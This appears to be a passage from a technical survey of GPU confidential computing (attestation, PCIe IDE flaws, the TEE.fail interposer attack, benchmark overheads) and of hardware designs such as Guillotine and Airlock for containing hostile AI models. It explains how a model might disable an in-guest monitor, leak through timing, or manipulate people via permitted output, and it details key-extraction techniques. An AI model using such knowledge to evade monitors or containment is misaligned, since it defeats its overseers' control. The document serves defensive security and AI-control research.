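The GPU's report covers the firmware running on the card, but not the guest driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange and expose the customer's data, including the model, even if the card is a genuine H100 and its report is correct. The customer therefore also has to verify the driver, through the CPU's quote and checks on the guest's disk.

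CENSUS also tried to rebuild the trusted software from source code to confirm that the measurements matched. This worked for the Intel program that signs quotes, but not for the TDX module, which keeps the guest separate from the hypervisor. Intel hadn't provided a way to reproduce that module, so customers had to accept Intel's value for its measurement. The guest also reported that MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, was unsupported, so customers couldn't use it to share an H100. CENSUS didn't determine whether Google, the hardware or the driver was responsible.

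### Letting the GPU into private memory with IDE and TDISP

With staging buffers, the CPU has to encrypt and copy everything in software. Two newer standards are meant to avoid that. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware, and TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a protected guest. Together they let a GPU access the guest's private memory directly through DMA.

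Before that happens, trusted software or firmware on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements, and the guest decides whether to accept the card. The CPU and GPU then encrypt the link, and a bit in each packet marks trusted requests. The IOMMU still translates the addresses. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the TDX module controls the translations for private memory, so the host can no longer direct the GPU to arbitrary private pages. However, the guest would lose the incidental protection of staging buffers, because the GPU could again reach memory that the guest's kernel uses.

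NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, covers both methods. But Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for driver version 590, report that both generations could use only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted through staging buffers | Encrypted through staging buffers |
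| NVLink traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Direct access to private memory | Not with driver 590 | Not with driver 590 |

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode lets one confidential guest use several GPUs. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode for speed, so the customer has to trust anyone who can reach the links and switches between the GPUs.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (December 2025) disclosed three flaws in the protocol. Each could lead a device or CPU to accept old or incorrect data.

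| Flaw | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | An attacker changes the order of packets without detection |
| CVE-2025-9613 | The receiver matches a reply to the wrong request |
| CVE-2025-9614 | The receiver accepts old packets after the link has changed its keys or closed a stream |

The second flaw involves tags, the numbers that match replies to requests. Suppose the CPU sends a read with tag 5, the read times out, and the CPU later uses tag 5 for a different read. If an attacker delays the first reply until then, the CPU may accept it as the reply to the second read.

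Intel staff found the flaws. Intel (2025) rated all three as low severity, with scores of 1.8 out of 10, because an attack would be complex and require high privileges. It published guidance and recommended updating to the first production release of TDX Connect, which was not yet available. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* also rates the flaws as low severity. The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. Confidential guests that use staging buffers don't rely on IDE, so the flaws matter mainly for the systems that will replace them. The organisation behind PCIe has drafted a correction to the standard.

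### The cost in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight B200s. For each comparison they used the same machine, disks and GPUs, and changed only whether confidential computing was on.

Calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed. The main slowdown on a single GPU came from submitting work to it, which took 15.7 microseconds per submission instead of 3.45. In one test, the language-model software vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, and each step produced one token (a word or part of a word) for each of eight requests. The extra 12.25 microseconds per submission should add about 2.3 milliseconds to each step. The measured step time rose by about that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds,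 and output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

Software can avoid most of this overhead by recording a long series of operations and submitting them together. Another large slowdown affected a program that normally copies results back while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for each copy. A patch removed the wait by moving the copying to a separate worker.

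| Workload on B200s | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU answering requests, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| One GPU answering requests, patched software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs answering requests | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs answering requests | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs giving short answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Eight GPUs training a model | 10–13% |

The rows cover different models, so only the comparison within each row is exact. Training has more overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18%. Loading a model also takes longer, but it happens only once. At the measured rates, copying 16 GB to a GPU would take about 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting a confidential guest takes, and didn't test whether the protection works.

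### TEE.fail and physical access

An attacker who can open the server can also place a device between the CPU and a memory module to record the encrypted traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, using only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The attack works without breaking the encryption because Intel and AMD server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. When the CPU signs something, it uses a secret number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records what each entry looks like when encrypted. If the CPU then uses entry 11, the attacker recognises it and learns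 that the four secret bits are 1011. Repeating this for the other groups reveals enough to work out the signing key.

The researchers obtained a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestation keys, from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. This let them forge a quote for any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, and passed every check while running GPU workloads with no protection. They didn't have to break the GPU because, as CENSUS had found, the customer relies on the CPU's quote to know that the guest and its driver are genuine.

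The attacker needs physical access and control of the host's kernel, which the server's owner has but an ordinary cloud customer does not. The danger is therefore greatest on networks where strangers rent out their own computers and cite attestation as a reason to trust them.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had said the same about two earlier attacks on memory, explaining that its type of encryption wasn't designed to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because it also considers such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

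Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing CPUs with an update. Customers can instead accept quotes only from CPUs they know are in a secure data centre. Several blockchain services that rely on this technology have begun to do so. Customers then have to trust the data centre's staff again, which confidential computing was supposed to make less necessary.

Some attacks need only software on the host. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that let an administrator change where the CPU sends MMIO traffic, which could compromise the integrity of a protected guest. AMD has fixed it in firmware for its main server processors and lists the minimum version that should appear in an attestation report, so a customer can refuse an unpatched host. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred a guest's data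 from the guest's use of the CPU cache. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its advice on side channels, so customers have to build the defence into their own software.

### What the host keeps, and what it can no longer inspect

Confidential computing doesn't protect availability. The host can pause the guest, refuse to start it or take away its GPU, and a failing card can bring down the server. A customer with a long training job should therefore save encrypted checkpoints where the host can't delete them.

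Encryption doesn't restrict hostile code inside the guest either. A customer can load malware into a confidential guest as easily as any other, and attestation will succeed as long as the malware started correctly. The guest can still send malformed packets to the host's network code, as in PwnEscape. The host therefore needs second-stage page tables, an IOMMU and patches just as much as before.

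Confidential computing also removes some ways of detecting an attack. An operator can read an ordinary guest's memory from outside to look for malware or check what an AI agent is doing, and the guest can't turn this monitoring off. A confidential guest blocks it by design. The GPU's firewall also hides most of the card's registers from the host, and NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of GPU programs even inside the guest because the profiler could leak protected data. The host can still observe network traffic, power use and timing. It could also learn something about the GPU's activity from the unencrypted queue headers, which Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to protect.

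Whether an AI company should hide a model's memory from the host depends on who runs the server. If the company owns the server and wants to contain the model, hiding the memory removes a useful safeguard. If it rents the server, it may want to hide the weights from the cloud provider but still monitor the model. It could run monitoring software in the guest and use attestation to confirm that the software was present at the start. But an attestation quote describes what the guest loaded, so it wouldn't reveal that the model had later taken over the guest's kernel and disabled the monitor. It is safer to run the monitor in a second confidential guest and route all of the model's network traffic through it.

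## Guillotine: a proposed machine for isolating hostile AI models

A monitor in a second guest still shares a processor and memory chips with the model it is watching. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer that physically separates the two. The hypervisor has its own processors and memory, the model can't operate any device itself, and switches can disconnect the machine's cables. The design assumes that the model is the attacker and will study the machine to find a way out.

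The paper, written for a workshop on early ideas in operating systems, includes no prototype or measurements, and nobody appears to have built the machine since. The design depends on new chips from the start, because no ordinary server processor divides its cores and memory in this way. *Governed MCP* (2026) incorrectly describes Guillotine as running on existing processors, with custom chips as a later step.

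### Two sets of cores and memory

A Guillotine computer has model cores and hypervisor cores. After start-up, a model core runs only the model's code, and the hypervisor runs only on its own cores. Each set of cores has its own main memory and caches, and no model core is wired to the hypervisor's memory.

The hypervisor cores, however, are wired to control the model cores. They can pause a model core, read and change its registers, and run it one instruction at a time. They can also read and write the model's memory while its cores are paused, clear a model core's caches, and cut the core's power.

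Guillotine doesn't need some of the usual virtualisation hardware. A model core doesn't need second-stage page tables, because it has no connection to the memory those tables would protect. It handles its own timer interrupts and errors such as division by zero, so the hypervisor doesn't have to emulate them.

The hypervisor also locks each model core's memory-management hardware so that the model can't add or change pages of executable code. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from rewriting itself to become more capable. But the lock doesn't block new scripts run by an interpreter such as Python, which treats them as data and can run them without creating an executable page. It also doesn't block new GPU programs, which are just data to the CPU. The lock would, however, obstruct an AI agent that has a legitimate reason to compile and test software.

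### How a request reaches a device

A model core can't access the registers of a GPU, network card or drive. Instead, the hypervisor grants it ports, each of which gives it permission to use one device. Each port has an address in memory that both the model core and the hypervisor can access.

1. A model core writes the data and a description of the request to the shared area.
2. It writes to the port's address, which interrupts a hypervisor core.
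3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card.
4. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared area and interrupts the model core.

A filter limits how often a model core can interrupt the hypervisor, so a flood of requests can't keep the hypervisor from doing other work. The design also forbids SR-IOV, the PCIe feature that provides virtual functions, because the hypervisor must be able to inspect every exchange with a device.

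### Switches, cables and fire

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The two mildest leave the model running with its ports available, possibly with restrictions. The other four cut the model off from its ports.

| Level | Processors | Cables |
|---|---|---|
| Severed | On, but the model can't use any port | Connected |
| Offline | Off | Disconnected, but reusable |
| Decapitation | Off | Damaged, so someone has to replace them |
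| Immolation | Destroyed | Destroyed, along with the cooling system and other equipment |

An administrator's console, with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores, controls the switches for the last three levels. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

A disconnected network cable is a stronger barrier than a page table, because no flaw in the hypervisor can reconnect it. But disconnecting the cable can't retrieve data the model has already sent, or stop a copy running elsewhere. Going offline also erases ordinary main memory, so investigators would want to examine the model at the severed level first.

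Edera, which sells its own hypervisor, questions in *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* whether a plan that includes burning down a data centre reflects a realistic threat. This objection applies mainly to burning the data centre. A switch that cuts power or a network link is ordinary equipment that an operator could add to an existing server.

A Guillotine machine would go offline whenever its hypervisor failed one of its own checks or received an unexpected machine check exception. On some servers, a card that stops responding causes such an exception, so one faulty GPU could disconnect the whole machine until people brought it back online. That may be acceptable for confining a dangerous model, but it makes the design a poor choice for a server that several customers share.

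### Compared with a passthrough server

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used a typical passthrough setup to run research teams' code without checking it first. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), each virtual machine had 10 CPU cores, 128 GB of memory, a 4 TB drive and passthrough access to one V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

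| | Passthrough server | Guillotine |
|---|---|---|
| Cores and caches | Guest and host code can share a core, and usually share the largest cache | Separate cores and caches |
| Main memory | Page tables divide shared memory | Separate memory, plus a shared area for requests |
| GPU registers | The guest's driver writes to them directly | The model has no access |
| GPU data transfers | The GPU reads and writes the guest's memory by DMA, within the IOMMU's limits | The hypervisor arranges each transfer |
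| Network and disk | Host code usually handles the guest's requests | Hypervisor code handles the model's requests |

The last row is nearly the same in both columns because the code that acts for the model still has to accept input from it, even though Guillotine moves that code to a different processor.

### Leaks and escapes that separation would remove

VMScape, which leaks data through a shared branch predictor, can't work if the guest and the hypervisor never use the same core. Hertogh et al. (2023) tried a milder version of this separation on ordinary processors with Quarantine, a system that runs programs on different cores if they need protection from each other. It protects against every attack of this type that depends on state inside a single core, including undiscovered ones. Quarantine also has to divide the last-level cache because the cores share it, whereas Guillotine's hypervisor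 would have its own.

Separate memory should also prevent a model from using Rowhammer on the hypervisor's page tables, if the shared area isn't on the same chips as the hypervisor's memory. And because the model can't write to a device's registers, it can't crash the machine with a strange configuration write, hang the GPU through its control registers or make a network card forge an interrupt. These protections would fail only if the hypervisor passed on a harmful request.

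### Flaws in the hypervisor's own code

PwnEscape exploited host code that checked a packet's header once and relied on it after it had changed. Guillotine's shared area makes a similar mistake possible. The hypervisor might check a request to send 1,000 bytes. If the model changed the length to 60,000 before the hypervisor copied the data, the hypervisor would read past the end of the message. Separate caches don't help, because the hypervisor makes the faulty access itself. It can avoid the problem by copying each request into private memory before checking it.

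Mickens and colleagues want developers to prevent such errors through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They cite seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified this way. Guillotine's hypervisor could be simpler than most because it doesn't have to share processors among guests, and Edera considers this simplification the paper's most valuable idea. But the proof would also have to cover the device drivers and the encrypted network connections, because these process the model's input too.

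*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests that developers could verify a lightweight hypervisor. It reports that a security expert was confident in existing hypervisors such as KVM, but the KVM flaws of 2026 make that confidence harder to justify.

Compromised devices are another gap in Guillotine's design. The hypervisor operates the GPU and network card, so both are on the trusted side of the boundary. A card with altered firmware could try to read or overwrite the hypervisor's memory by DMA. The paper doesn't specify an IOMMU, but the machine would need one, with ATS turned off or blocked.

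The model could also time the hypervisor's answers to learn something about its activity. It could cause harm without breaking any boundary. Edera gives the example of a model that influences people by writing convincing emails, which the hypervisor would deliver as permitted output.

### The difficulty with GPUs

Guillotine treats a GPU as an outside device, although Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs perform most of a model's computation. Someone therefore has to decide where the GPU's driver runs. If it runs on the hypervisor cores, an attacker who controls the GPU could exploit flaws in the driver, as GPUBreach did, and gain control of the hypervisor. If it runs on the model cores, the hypervisor has to check the commands it produces. To recognise a dangerous command, the hypervisor has to understand the GPU's page tables and programs, and NVIDIA doesn't document all of the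 relevant hardware.

Both arrangements add delays. In Asad and Grunseid's test on a B200, vLLM submitted work to the GPU about 185 times per step, and each step took 4.51 milliseconds. For a rough estimate, suppose each submission needed one extra exchange between a model core and a hypervisor core. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) measured 9.9 microseconds for a signal and reply between two protected guests on a small development board. At that speed, the exchanges would add about 1.8 milliseconds to each step and reduce output by about 29%, not counting the time to examine each request. Guillotine's chips might signal faster, and software could submit operations in larger batches, as it does to reduce the slowdown from confidential computing.

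Using dedicated cores doesn't necessarily slow a machine down. *SplitX* (Landau, Ben-Yehuda and Gordon) earlier proposed running guests and hypervisors on separate cores to make virtual machines faster, because switching a core between the two takes time. Guillotine's extra overhead comes from putting the hypervisor in the path of every request. Edera expects this to create serious bottlenecks for GPU workloads and criticises the Guillotine paper for not discussing performance.

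The overhead would be far higher if the hypervisor also had to handle data moving between GPUs. Encrypting NVLink traffic alone slowed training in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and copying it all through a few processor cores would reduce bandwidth much more.

A practical version would probably put all of a model's GPUs inside the boundary, leave the links between them alone, and inspect only the traffic entering or leaving the group. This design would lose some of Guillotine's proposed protections, because the hypervisor could no longer check each request to a GPU. It would also need a new way to read GPU memory, which holds the model's weights.

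To stop models from improving one another, a Guillotine hypervisor refuses network connections from other Guillotine hypervisors. Taken literally, this rule prevents an operator from splitting a model that is too large for one machine across several Guillotine machines. The designers would have to allow an exception for machines that run parts of the same model, or build one hypervisor that controls several servers.

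### Later designs

In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, Schneier (2025) presented Guillotine as a response to AI safety policies that lack strong technical enforcement. Designs from 2026 apply parts of the idea using more conventional hardware.

Airlock puts an AI agent in one confidential guest and the software that enforces its limits in another. The agent's guest has only two devices, a connection for messages and a file system, and the second guest operates both. Even an agent that takes over its own kernel has no other approved route to the network or a disk. Bulk transfers are slower, with 51% to 70% less throughput than between two programs in one guest, but the average time across 12 typical agent tasks rose only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds.

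Most of that time was spent waiting for the agent's language model, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Airlock therefore confined the agent's program but not the model, and the tests provide no evidence about GPUs. The two guests also share a processor. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that an agent working with a hostile host could still pass information by timing its actions or competing for shared hardware.

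NVIDIA's BlueField-4 is closer to Guillotine's separate processor. It is a data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processor cores. In NVIDIA's Astra design, the DPU controls all network traffic entering or leaving a server. Customers still move data directly through fast network cards, but only the DPU can change the cards' settings. NVLink traffic between GPUs doesn't cross the DPU, according to WWT, a technology reseller. The boundary therefore surrounds the GPUs as a group and doesn't separate them from each other.

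A related product, Sentry, runs on the same DPU. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that the DPU is on the path between an agent and its model, and that Sentry can quarantine an agent that tries to cross its boundary. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds and works even if the host is compromised. It has published few details, and Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*.

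*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) objects to shutdown switches in general, because turning off a whole chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. It proposes circuits that slow a GPU down by restricting its caches and on-chip memory. In simulations of an A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the GPU settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. Throttling would hinder an attack that needs a lot of computation, but it would do little to stop a model from sending out a stolen password. Disconnecting the network cable would prevent that.
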